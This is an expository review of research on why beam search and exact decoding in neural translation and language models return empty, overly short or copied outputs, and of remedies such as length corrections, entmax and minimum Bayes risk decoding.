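Label smoothing also doesn't explain the probability of EOS. EOS never occurs as the first token of a training sentence, so it should be among the least probable first tokens. But in Shi and colleagues' German-English model without smoothing, EOS had an average log-probability of −8.94 as the first token, compared with −27.50 for the least probable token, which made EOS about 100 million times as probable.

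They attribute this to the use of a single EOS symbol for sentences of every length. The model represents its current position in the output as a vector h_t and each token as a vector e. It computes the probability of EOS from how well the two match:

P(EOS at step t) ∝ exp(h_t · e_EOS)

The model compares a changing position vector with the same EOS vector at every step. The EOS vector has to match the end of both a 5-word sentence and a 50-word sentence without matching any position where the text should continue. Since a sentence can have translations of various lengths, the model spreads the probability of EOS over a range of positions. It also assigns some to lengths that never occurred in training, including zero.

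To test this, Shi and colleagues gave each length its own EOS symbol, adding 512 symbols to the vocabulary. A five-word translation ended in the symbol for length five, and the decoder stopped only when the symbol matched the current length. From German to English, the log-probability of stopping immediately fell from −9.41 to −30.7, as low as that of the least probable tokens. The share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, and it was 2% or less in the other three translation directions. Shi and colleagues also switched off label smoothing for the new symbols, but that can't explain most of the change, because removing smoothing altogether had left 43% of outputs empty.

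The remedy worked less well for outputs that were short but not empty. The German-English length ratio rose from 0.26 to 0.74, so the translations were still about a quarter too short. The remedy may be weaker here because the symbols for short lengths occur in training, at the end of short sentences, while the symbol for length zero never does.

Shi and colleagues also varied how predictable the target length was. They measured its uncertainty, given the source length, as a perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely lengths. The English-German training data had a perplexity of 27.4, and the model trained on it without smoothing returned 42.5% empty outputs. They then removed sentence pairs with unusual target lengths. Keeping the most common 75% of lengths cut the perplexity to 12.4 and the empty outputs to 20%. Keeping 50% cut the perplexity to 6.9 and the empty outputs to 1%. Uncertain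 length is not the only factor, because the Japanese-Chinese data had a perplexity of 12.0, about the same as the English-German data after the milder filter, but the model trained on it returned only 2% empty outputs.

Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, also found that models predict EOS badly. They tested, for example, whether tokens given a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. They supplied the true preceding tokens throughout, so exposure bias could not affect the results. The probabilities for EOS were much less reliable than those for other frequent tokens. When one English-German model gave EOS a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the sentence ended there only 60% of the time. But the one Transformer they tested underestimated EOS overall, and its translations still got worse with a wider beam. Their test groups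 probabilities into bands of five percentage points, which is too coarse to show whether an EOS probability of 1 in 10,000 should have been 1 in a billion.

They then trained a small correction that makes EOS less probable while much of the source sentence remains untranslated, and also adjusts the probabilities of the other tokens. Widening the Transformer's beam from 4 to 12 lowered BLEU by 1.2 points without the correction and by 0.4 points with it.

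### Training against early endings

A translation can also stop too early after several good words. Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021), in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, measured how often a model scores such a fragment above the whole. They cut each reference translation at every possible point, put EOS there, and compared the result with the full translation. The oversmoothing rate is the share of these cuts that score higher. At step t, a cut scores higher if

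P(EOS | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) > P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where yₙ is the final EOS. In the worked example, "A B C D" has four possible cuts, and only the empty output beats the full sentence, so the rate is 25%. The ideal rate isn't necessarily zero, because some fragments are acceptable sentences. Kulikov and colleagues measured rates from 34% to 56% in trained translation systems.

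They continued training these systems with an extra loss that penalises every truncated translation that scores above the full one. With the strongest penalty, the rate fell to 3% in the best case and 17% in the worst. Perplexity on the reference translations, which measures how well a model predicts them word by word, hardly changed. Models that predict the training text about equally well can therefore differ greatly in how they score early endings. This fits Sountsov and Sarawagi's argument that the difference barely affects the ordinary loss.

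With a wide beam, the penalty made translations shrink less and improved their BLEU. But a wide beam still gave worse translations than a narrow one, and the penalty did not clearly improve results at the narrow widths people normally use. Kulikov and colleagues could not explain why narrow beams work so well.

Another approach lets the model give early endings no probability at all. Softmax can make a token extremely improbable, but never impossible. Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, replaced it with a function called 1.5-entmax. If a token has the raw score z, its probability is

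p = max(0, 1 + (z − τ)/2)²

where τ is the value that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Any token whose score is 2 or more below τ gets exactly zero. For three tokens with scores of 1, 0 and −3, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, while 1.5-entmax gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0. If EOS gets zero at the first step, the empty output is impossible at any beam width.

Peters and Martins counted how often the empty output scored above the output of a width-5 beam search in six translation directions. Without label smoothing, this happened 4% to 23% of the time with softmax and less than 1% of the time with 1.5-entmax. BLEU was also 0.6 to 1.1 points higher with 1.5-entmax. *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) reports a similar drop on a larger English-German dataset, from 29.8% to 0.2%.

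Label smoothing can undo this benefit. With α = 0.1, the share for 1.5-entmax stayed around 1% between German and English but rose to 44% from English to Romanian. These tests compare the beam's output only with the empty one, so they don't show whether other outputs that are too short still score too high.

### Scarce data and ambiguous tasks

Too little training data can also make empty outputs more probable. Forster and colleagues tested a Transformer and a neural version of an older model, the hidden Markov model. The hidden Markov model's most probable output was almost never empty for languages with at least 10,000 training examples, but it was empty 8.65% of the time for languages with fewer than 1,000. For Zarma, with 56 examples, it was empty for 81% of the test words. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) addresses a shortage of long examples by joining several randomly chosen sentence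 pairs into one. However, Shi and colleagues reduced empty outputs by removing training pairs, because the remaining pairs had more predictable lengths.

The number of acceptable outputs matters too. Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, varied it while keeping the model design and the target sentences the same. They cut words from the end of each source sentence before giving it to a translation model, keeping anywhere from 100% of the words to none. The less of the source a model received, the more translations were plausible and the more the output length depended on the beam width. Wide beams gave outputs that were far too short, while greedy search gave outputs that were too long. Random samples from the same models had nearly the right length on average at every setting, so the models had learned roughly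 how long translations should be, even though their most probable outputs were much too short.

Riley and Chiang found that label smoothing, which also spreads probability over more outputs, had very little effect on length bias. They concluded that a wider spread of probability can't by itself explain why the bias grows as the source sentence is cut. Stahlberg and Kumar varied ambiguity by generating artificial English-like translations of German sentences with more or less randomness in word choice and order. As the randomness increased, their softmax models' most probable outputs became much worse relative to beam search's. The decline was much smaller with separate yes-or-no probabilities and the reduced weight of 0.2.

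## Would a perfect model still have a bad most probable output?

The explanations in the previous section treat an empty mode as a fault in the model. Some researchers argue that even a perfect model, one that gives every output its true probability, could have a bad mode, because the most probable output can be very unlike the usual ones.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, uses a biased coin to explain why random draws almost never produce the most probable outcome. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are more than 10²⁸ such sequences, so real tosses nearly always give around 60 heads. A perfect model of this coin would still have 100 heads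 as its most probable output, even though real tosses would almost never produce it.

### Samples and beam search outputs

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that translation models are similar, because the mode holds so little of the probability that it is a poor guide to what the model has learned. They trained Transformers to translate German, Nepali and Sinhala to and from English, with about 5.9 million sentence pairs for German and far fewer for the other two languages.

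They kept some sentence pairs out of training and compared the human translations in those pairs with the model's beam search outputs and random samples. If the model fits the data well, its samples should resemble the human translations.

The samples had about the right length, while the beam search outputs were usually too short. Eikema and Aziz also compared word and word-pair frequencies with those in the training data. The human translations generally matched best, followed by the samples and then the beam search outputs.

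They then drew 1,000 samples for each sentence in the held-out data and in separate test sets. The ranges below cover the different translation directions.

| | Held-out sentences | German test set | Nepali and Sinhala test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the probability that the samples covered | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences with 1,000 different samples | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |
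| Sentences whose samples included the beam search output | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

So for many sentences, sampling from the model rarely produces the beam search output. The empty output is rare too. It appeared among the samples for 7.2% to 29.1% of the held-out sentences, and only 1.2 times on average when it did appear. This suggests an average probability of between about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 3,000.

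A single sample is usually a worse translation than the beam search output. On the English-to-German test set, samples averaged 20.5 on METEOR, a translation score, against 34.9 for beam search. But when Eikema and Aziz used the human translation to pick the best of 30 samples, the result beat beam search in all twelve of their tests. They therefore recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses an output by comparing many samples, instead of searching for the most probable one.

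These experiments show that a model with a short mode can still produce translations of the right length on average. But they could not have detected the kind of error that makes the mode empty. Suppose empty translations really occur once in a billion sentences, but the model produces them once in 10,000. Its samples would be only 0.01% too short on average, even though the empty output would be 100,000 times too probable.

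Eikema and Aziz also call the mode "essentially arbitrary", which goes too far. If it were a random pick from many similar translations, it would usually be reasonable. But exact search shows that the mode is empty for about half of the sentences in several systems. *Making the Most of your Model* objects that the mode's low probability can't fully explain why it is bad, because the most probable outputs of a given length are often good. Those outputs are even less probable than an empty mode.

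*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) also found that samples from translation models vary more than human translations. It compared pairs of translations of the same sentence using BLEU, where a lower score means the two are less alike. From English to French, two human translations scored 44.5 on average and two samples from the model scored 28.6. From English to German, the scores were 32.1 and 24.2. Because the models spread their probability over more varied translations than people produce, less is left for each good one. Part of the gap may come from the training data, since text from the web is probably more varied than the work of professional translators.

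### Rare noise with little variety

Yoshida and colleagues show how a perfect model can acquire a bad mode from its training data. Suppose an input has N good outputs, all equally probable. With probability ε, noise replaces a training example with one of M bad outputs, also equally probable. A perfect model then gives these probabilities:

each good output: (1 − ε)/N

each bad output: ε/M

The mode is good as long as (1 − ε)/N is greater than ε/M. Rearranging gives

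ε < 1/(1 + N/M)

Yoshida and colleagues work out two cases with ten bad outputs. In the first, a simple sentence has 20 possible translations, so the mode is a correct translation as long as noise affects less than 1/(1 + 20/10), or 1/3, of the examples.

In the second case, a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, and the limit falls to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If noise affects one example in a trillion, each bad abstract is about 10¹⁷ times as probable as any good one. Yet only one in a trillion samples from this model would be a bad abstract.

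Yoshida and colleagues call such bad outputs "low-entropy distractors". Entropy measures variety, and these outputs become the mode because the probability of the noise is divided among so few of them. The empty output is an extreme case because there is only one. If 1 in 10,000 training translations were empty, the empty output would be the mode for any sentence with at least 10,000 equally probable translations. A sentence would have that many if translating it involved 14 independent choices between two equally probable wordings, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384.

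Real translations are not equally probable, so the limits in these examples are only illustrative. A bad output becomes the mode when it is more probable than any good one. In grammatical error correction, Stahlberg and colleagues found that the most probable output had a probability of 40% on average, so the same bad output would have to occur about 40% of the time to become the mode.

A perfect model in this argument matches the true distribution of translations rather than memorising its training set. Even if a Spanish-English training set contains only "Hello" as a translation of "Hola", a perfect model would also give some probability to "Greetings" and "Hello there", because other translators would use them. It would also reproduce the true rate of noise.

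Repetitive noise harms the mode and hardly affects sampling, but noise with a lot of variety has the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine good 100-word stories in which each word has a 1 in 10 chance of a spelling mistake. Samples from a perfect model would contain ten mistakes on average, and the chance of a sample with none would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. (Yoshida and colleagues give 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance that every word is wrong.) The mode would still have no mistakes, because at each word the correct spelling is more probable than any misspelling.

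### Copied source sentences

Ott and colleagues had already found a real example of repetitive noise. In two standard training sets, English-German and English-French, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the "translations" were mostly copies of the source sentence. This noise is repetitive because a sentence has only one exact copy, even though it has many translations.

Their English-French model copied the source more often as the beam widened, from 2.6% of outputs with greedy search to 3.5% at width 20. To test whether copies in the training data caused this, they took English-German data without copies and replaced a random share of the translations with the source sentence. Replacing 1% lowered BLEU by 3.3 points at width 20. Replacing 10% cut BLEU by more than half at every width except greedy search.

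Token probabilities explain why wide beams suffer most. The first word of a copy has a low probability, roughly the rate of copies in the training data, so a narrow beam drops it. After about three copied tokens, the model is almost certain to continue copying, so the copy loses hardly any more probability. If copying starts with a probability of 0.01, the complete copy might end up close to that, while a good 20-word translation with a log-probability of −8 has a probability of only 0.0003.

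Copies are about as long as real translations, so length bias does not explain this failure. Ott and colleagues ranked outputs by length-normalised scores, and the copies still ranked highest.

Filtering poor sentence pairs out of the training data reduced the damage, as did discarding finished outputs that shared at least half of their words with the source. Together, these remedies improved BLEU by 0.5 points over the original system. When Ott and colleagues trained a model only on a small, clean part of the data, wider beams improved its translations. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports a follow-up experiment in which beam search copied the source about half the time when about 10% of the training examples were copies.

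Ott and colleagues pointed out that even if a model matched the data perfectly, its most probable output might be a copy of the source sentence, if no single translation were as probable as copying. Their own models did not match the data perfectly. When the training data contained few copies, the models' samples contained too few exact copies, as well as partial copies that had never occurred in training. Exact and partial copies together were about as frequent as copies in the training data.

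### Exact modes of larger models

Yoshida and colleagues reduced the memory that exact search needs and ran it on several models. They tested a Chinese-English translation model and a version of GPT-2 that they trained to write the last sentence of a five-sentence story. They also gave 1,000 instructions and questions to LLaMA-7B, a general language model, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it tuned to answer users.

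| Model | Empty modes | Average probability of the empty output |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English translation | 57.7% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| GPT-2 (story endings) | 28.7% | 4 or 5 in 10,000 |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

The LLaMA models also had other bad modes. LLaMA-7B's mode was often a repetition of the prompt, and Guanaco's was often part of the prompt. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was the word "nooutput" in angle brackets, which looks like a placeholder from its training data. These outputs fit the idea of a low-entropy distractor, since each prompt has only one exact repetition and the placeholder is always the same.

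The prompts are also consistent with this. When LLaMA-7B's mode was non-empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. Alpaca and Guanaco tended to have empty modes for open-ended questions, which have many acceptable answers.

Tuning seems to help in two ways. The data for Alpaca and Guanaco always contained full answers, and both models gave the empty output less probability than LLaMA-7B did. Tuning also concentrates probability on fewer continuations, which leaves more for the best answer. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of next-token choices in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Tuning reduced it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. With 3 choices per token, a 20-token answer has about 3.5 billion equally probable versions, compared with about 38 at 1.2 choices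 per token. Yang and colleagues did not search for the most probable outputs, so the link to empty outputs is an inference.

In the translation model, the mode was more often empty for longer source sentences, even though the empty output became less probable. That probability fell only moderately, while a full translation loses probability with every token. At the average log-probability of −0.40 per token that Shi and colleagues measured for German-English, ten more tokens make a translation about 55 times less probable. Yoshida and colleagues found a similar pattern in the LLaMA models, where the mode was more often empty for prompts with longer reference answers, although the empty output's probability fell or stayed roughly the same.

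### Good outputs at a fixed length

To look for modes that weren't empty, Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of an exact length. The table shows the results for a Chinese headline about bomb explosions that killed four people in a tourist area of Thailand.

| Length in tokens | Most probable output | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | −7.91 |
| 4 | "Four people died" | −9.22 |
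| 8 | "In Thailand, four people died." | −10.37 |
| 12 | "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." | −9.60 |

The 12-token translation is good, but it is less probable than the empty output. It is more probable than both the 8-token version, which leaves out the bombing, and the best 10-token version (−10.63), which mentions a bomb blast but not the tourist area.

Yoshida and colleagues describe the outputs at a sufficient length as almost always good, but their exact searches stopped at 12 tokens. As with Stahlberg and Byrne's minimum length, the search soon becomes too slow for longer outputs. Twelve tokens are enough for most of the story endings, and all 30 randomly chosen examples were grammatical and relevant. The evidence is weaker for translation, because many source sentences need 25 tokens or more and some of the 10-token results break off, as in "The best chemical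 substances were discussed when we."

These results are consistent with Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that exact search with a minimum length still returned translations that were far too short. A minimum length lets the search choose among outputs of different lengths, including fragments just above the limit, while an exact length does not. When Stahlberg and Byrne set the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored slightly better than beam search.

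Noise in the training data could also produce such fragments. Ott and colleagues note that some training translations cover only part of the source. Suppose a full translation involves 20 choices between two equally likely wordings, and 1% of the training translations stop halfway, after ten choices. Each full translation then has a probability of about 1 in a million, and each half translation about 1 in 100,000. A perfect model would therefore rank every half translation above every full one, even though only 1% of translations stop halfway.

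For longer translations, Yoshida and colleagues replaced exact search with a guided beam search. They trained a classifier to predict from a partial output how many tokens were still to come. The search ranks partial outputs by

log P(partial output) + log P(final length is L | partial output)

They compared the guided search with a simpler beam search that blocks EOS until the target length and then forces it. The simpler search often reached the target length in the middle of a sentence. For a quotation about rain, it produced "Andrada said: 'It's raining that doesn't", while the guided search produced a complete sentence that was about 9,000 times as probable.

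With a beam of 5 and the output length fixed to that of the human translation, the guided search found the more probable output for 62.5% of sentences and the simpler search for 26.4%. The guided outputs scored 63.9 on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 59.9 for the simpler search. Their BLEU scores were almost the same, at 17.3 and 17.4. Looking for more probable translations at a fixed length did no clear harm and probably helped.

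### When a bad mode does show model error

The noise argument proves that a bad mode can occur without model error, though model error may still contribute to any particular bad mode. Yoshida and colleagues do not claim that current models fit their data perfectly. *Making the Most of your Model* argues that anyone who blames the model should first show that the training data do not already imply the bad mode.

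The data can often explain copying, because the training sets contained enough copies to make a copy more probable than most individual translations. Empty outputs are harder to explain this way. Shi and colleagues' models often returned them with a wide beam, although the training data contained none. A perfect model of that data would give empty outputs almost no probability. Yoshida and colleagues attribute their story model's empty modes to model error, because the stories were much cleaner than translation data. They suspect that the extra training did not fully replace what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where a text ends.

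Yan and colleagues trained a model with label smoothing and one without it on the same data, and label smoothing nearly doubled the share of empty modes. A perfect model of that data would have only one rate of empty modes, so at least one of the two models must be wrong. The cause of empty modes in LLaMA-7B and the Chinese-English model is still unknown, because nobody has compared the probability of the empty output with its true rate in their training data.

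Eikema adds in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* that each input has many outputs in the noise argument, but usually just one in a real training set. Meister and colleagues suggest that a perfect model would have a bad mode even without noise, because people avoid text that is too predictable, so the most predictable output would be unlike human writing. Eikema objects that people do not normally write empty or broken translations either, and that models for more constrained tasks have good modes.

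Eikema explains bad modes by arguing that a model has to treat similar contexts alike to handle new ones. For example, a model might see "she drank the hot tea" and "she drank the cold lemonade" once each in training. If it treats the two contexts as equivalent, it will give "lemonade" some probability after "hot". Small errors like this at every token would take probability away from good sentences, until a bad output had the highest probability even though that probability was low. Eikema offers this as a hypothesis, without experiments. If it is correct, these bad modes are model errors, but cleaning the training data would not remove them.

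## What happens when the score is corrected for length or replaced?

A decoder can adjust the score to offset its bias toward short outputs, or choose an output by a criterion other than highest probability. Neither approach changes the trained model, so anyone can apply them to an existing system.

### Three corrections for length

Murray and Chiang describe three corrections in common use. Let s be an output's log-probability and m its number of tokens, counting EOS. Length normalisation divides one by the other, which gives the average log-probability per token:

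s / m

Google's 2016 translation system divides by a quantity that grows more slowly than the length, where α sets the strength and α = 0 means no correction:

s / [(5 + m)^α / (5 + 1)^α]

A word reward adds a constant γ for every token:

s + γm

In the worked example from the first section, the correct sentence had probability 0.6 at each of five steps and lost to an empty output, which had probability 0.1. Under all three corrections, the correct sentence beats the empty output.

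| Score | "A B C D" (m = 5) | Empty output (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −2.55 | −2.30 |
| Length normalisation | −0.51 | −2.30 |
| Google's formula, α = 0.3 | −2.19 | −2.30 |
| Word reward, γ = 0.6 | 0.45 | −1.70 |

The gap was small, so any α above about 0.2 or any γ above about 0.06 would have been enough. Too large a reward instead favours padding, because adding a token raises the score whenever the token's probability exceeds e^(−γ), which is 0.55 for γ = 0.6.

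Murray and Chiang regard these formulas as changes to the model rather than to the search. On this view, a search error under a corrected score means failing to find the output with the best corrected score, which is usually no longer the empty output.

### Tuning the reward

Length normalisation has nothing to tune, but a word reward needs a value for γ. Murray and Chiang treat s + γm as the score of a new model that compares whole outputs instead of single tokens. To fit the reference translations, γ should rise when the new model's outputs are too short on average and fall when they are too long. They estimate the average length from the output that beam search returns, which gives a simple update:

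γ ← γ + η × (reference length − output length)

Here η is the step size. They started at γ = 0.2, translated about 1,000 sentences, updated γ from the length differences, and repeated this until γ hardly changed.

The table shows the effect on their Russian-English system, with BLEU first and the length ratio in brackets.

| Score | Width 10 | Width 150 | Width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 24.9 (0.90) | 22.5 (0.81) | 3.7 (0.31) |
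| Tuned word reward | 26.5 (0.98) | 26.5 (0.98) | 25.7 (1.02) |
| Length normalisation | 26.2 (0.96) | 26.3 (0.97) | 25.3 (1.02) |

Missing text accounts for the whole collapse in the first row. At a length ratio of 0.31, BLEU's brevity penalty is about 0.11, so without the penalty the score at width 1,000 would be about 34, higher than the 28 or so at width 10. The words the system did return matched the references well, partly because many came from short, easy sentences. On sentences of ten words or fewer, widening the beam to 1,000 lowered the uncorrected system's score by less than 2 BLEU points.

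The corrections remove most of the harm from a wide beam, but a wide beam still has little or no advantage over a narrower one. The tuned reward scored 26.5 at width 10 and at most 26.6 at greater widths. Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search under length normalisation also did no better than ordinary beam search.

The best reward, γ, depends on the beam width because the update compares the reference with whatever beam search returns at that width. For Russian-English, γ fell from 0.716 at width 10 to 0.562 at width 1,000. A likely reason is that, although wide beams shorten uncorrected outputs, they find more long outputs once the reward makes those score well. But for English-French, γ rose from 0.353 at width 10 to 0.475 at width 200, so there is no general rule for adjusting it.

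A poorly chosen γ can lower BLEU considerably. When Murray and Chiang varied γ between 0 and 1.2 at width 50, BLEU changed by more than 5 points for German-English and more than 4.5 for Russian-English. Tuning γ took about seven minutes for German-English at width 10 but almost 18 hours at width 75. A correction can also lower BLEU slightly when outputs are not too short. The English-French outputs were already 3% too long at width 10, and the reward lowered BLEU from 25.8 to 25.5.

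No correction based on length can remove bad outputs that are as long as good ones, such as copies of the source sentence. A 20-token copy with a probability of 0.01 has an average log-probability of about −0.23 per token, so it scores higher than a good translation of the same length at −0.40. A word reward doesn't help either, because it adds the same amount to both.

Conversation models have a similar problem. *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (2020) reports that beam search with length-normalised scores produced degenerate replies. These replies had extremely low perplexity, meaning that the model gave their tokens high probability on average. Because the search did find high-scoring text, the study attributes the bad replies mainly to model errors.

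### When the search should stop

Correcting the score for length also affects when the search can safely stop. Unlike a plain log-probability, the average log-probability per token can rise as the output grows, so a search that stops as soon as a finished output ranks first may miss a longer one with a better average.

Yang, Huang and Ma's *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* provides a stopping rule that allows for this. Suppose the best unfinished output has a total log-probability S and no output may exceed R tokens. Even if every remaining token had probability 1, its average could never be better than S/R. The search can therefore stop once

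S/R ≤ the best average among finished outputs

For example, suppose R is 10 and the best finished output averages −0.51. An unfinished output with a total of −4 might still reach an average of −0.40, so the search continues. Once the best unfinished total drops to −5.1, no unfinished output can beat the finished one.

Yang, Huang and Ma tested the rule on Chinese-English translation. With length normalisation and beams of about 15, the new rule alone raised BLEU from 34.1 to 35.0. The outputs were still too short, with a length ratio of 0.92. They set R to a length that a small neural network predicted from the source sentence, so part of the gain may come from that prediction.

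They then used the predicted length in the score itself. One method adds a word reward only up to the predicted length, so words beyond that point get no reward. Another, called BP-Norm, adds the logarithm of BLEU's brevity penalty to the average log-probability, with the predicted length in place of the reference length. An output half as long as predicted loses 1 point, which is a large penalty when good average log-probabilities are around −0.5. With BP-Norm, a wider beam helped a little, raising BLEU from 35.8 with beams of about 15 to 36.2 with beams of about 40. The length ratio was 0.99 in both cases.

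Kasai and colleagues made a one-line change to the library version of beam search, adding a "patience factor" that multiplies the number of finished outputs the search must collect before it stops. A user can therefore make the search run longer without widening the beam.

### Why narrow beams work

A narrow beam gives good translations even without these corrections, although it often fails to find the most probable output. Researchers have tried to identify what a narrow beam selects for besides probability.

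Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, studied translation, summarisation and image captioning. They found that as the beam widens, the search more often returns outputs that start with very improbable tokens and continue with much more probable ones. These outputs tended to receive worse quality scores than less probable outputs without this pattern.

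Cohen and Beck call a departure from the greedy choice a "search discrepancy". Its size can be measured as the difference in log-probability between the most likely token at that step and the one chosen. In the worked example, an immediate EOS has a discrepancy of log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79, while every token of the correct sentence has a discrepancy of 0. A limit of 1.5 would therefore exclude the empty output at any beam width. When Cohen and Beck barred large discrepancies, wide beams no longer lowered quality.

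This account covers copying as well as early endings, because a copied source sentence also begins with a very improbable token. Limiting discrepancies can therefore exclude copies at every beam width. The account identifies which outputs the model scores too highly, but it doesn't explain why.

In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) propose that beam search succeeds because it favours text in which information is evenly spread. They measure information by surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token. According to a hypothesis from cognitive science, when speakers can express the same content in several ways, they prefer to avoid sudden peaks of surprisal. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", the optional "that" marks the start of the clause, so the next word doesn't have to introduce the clause as well as carry its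 own meaning.

To connect this with beam search, Meister and colleagues subtract a penalty from the log-probability:

log P(y | x) − λ × Σₜ (uₜ − uₜ,min)²

Here uₜ is the surprisal of the token chosen at step t, uₜ,min is the surprisal of the most probable token at that step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, the best output is the ordinary mode. As λ grows without limit, the penalty rules out any departure from the most probable token, so the best output is the one that greedy search finds. With a version of the penalty for sets of outputs, the same limit gives beam search.

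The term inside the brackets equals the size of a discrepancy, so the two explanations are closely related. In the worked example, the penalty is zero for the full sentence and λ × 1.79², or 3.21λ, for the empty output. Without the penalty, the empty output led by 0.25, so the full sentence wins when λ exceeds about 0.08.

Meister and colleagues tested this penalty and several others on an English-French system. Plain beam search fell from 36.4 BLEU at width 5 to 14.7 at width 500. At that width, the penalised scores and length normalisation all gave between 35.1 and 36.4. The penalties did slightly better than normalisation, but normalisation prevented most of the loss without taking evenness into account, so these results only modestly support the hypothesis.

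Meister and colleagues also ran exact search with different values of λ and found that BLEU rose as surprisal became more even. This correlation can't show that evenness improves translations, because increasing λ also moves the result towards greedy search and away from empty outputs. Evenness alone isn't sufficient, since an empty output has only one token and its surprisal therefore has no variance. Of the penalties they tested with wide beams, those on variance and on the change in surprisal between neighbouring tokens worked worst. They suggest this is because neither directly penalises high surprisal.

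### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the output that is most similar, on average, to everything the model might write. A utility function u(h, y) measures how good the candidate h would be if y were the correct answer. The decoder draws N samples y₁, …, y_N from the model and returns the candidate with the highest average utility:

(1/N) × [u(h, y₁) + … + u(h, y_N)]

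The samples usually serve as the candidates too. No human reference is necessary, because the other samples take its place.

Suppose a model has only three possible outputs, and let the utility be the share of words that match at the same positions in two outputs. Two empty outputs count as a perfect match.

| Candidate | Probability | Utility against the three outputs, in order | Expected utility |
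|---|---|---|---|
| "The bus was late" | 0.35 | 1, 0.75, 0 | 0.54 |
| "The bus arrived late" | 0.25 | 0.75, 1, 0 | 0.51 |
| (empty) | 0.40 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 |

The empty output is the mode, but no other output is similar to it. The two sentences are similar to each other, so the probability of each raises the other's score, and "The bus was late" scores highest. Eikema and Aziz note that this method returns the mode if the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The sentences' similarity would then not count, and the empty output would score highest, with 0.40.

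Minimum Bayes risk decoding addresses the situation that Eikema and Aziz found in translation, where samples had about the right length but the most probable outputs were too short. It can't help a model whose samples are also too short. Jinnai (2025) points out in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* that the method selects an output near the centre of the model's own distribution, and that if the whole distribution is biased towards short sentences, its centre is too.

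Eikema and Aziz's first results were mixed. With 30 samples and METEOR as the utility, the method averaged 26.0 METEOR on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, against 24.3 for beam search. On the German test sets it averaged 34.4, against 37.1 for beam search. Using METEOR both to choose and to judge the translations favours the method.

*Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation*, by Borgeaud and Emerson (2019), applies a related idea to beam search outputs, treating each candidate as a vote for others that resemble it. Later work has mostly sampled candidates instead. To remove some of the worst samples, many systems use epsilon sampling, which never picks a token whose probability is below a small threshold.

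### Gains and costs in recent tests

Jinnai compared minimum Bayes risk decoding with beam search in speech recognition, using BLEU as the utility. The main measure was word error rate, the number of word errors divided by the length of the correct transcript. With OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 on clean English recordings, beam search had an error rate of 3.6% or 3.7% at widths 1, 5 and 20, while minimum Bayes risk decoding had 3.1% with four samples and 2.9% with 64. With the smallest Whisper model tested, beam search's error rate rose as the beam widened, from 6.7% at width 1 to 8.5% at width 20. Minimum Bayes risk decoding with four samples had an error rate of 5.4% on that model.

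Beam search had the lower error rate in some settings. A small recogniser trained on the same type of recordings had an error rate of 4.2% with a beam of 20 and 4.7% with eight samples. On recordings of meetings with added noise, Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 38.0% with beam search and 56.8% with 64 samples. However, MetricX, a neural metric of meaning, gave the sampled transcripts of those meetings slightly better scores.

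The cost has two parts. If generating an output costs G and comparing two outputs costs U, minimum Bayes risk decoding with N samples costs about

GN + UN²

while beam search with width B costs about GB. With 64 samples, the decoder generates 64 outputs and makes 4,096 comparisons. With eight samples, it makes only 64, and in Jinnai's tests this was often enough for most of the gain. Faster methods reduce the number of comparisons to around N log N, but the decoder still has to generate every sample.

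Further training can remove the need for this slower decoding when the model is used. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) studies models that mark errors in translations. After further training on outputs chosen by minimum Bayes risk decoding, a model using greedy search performed as well as one using the slower method.

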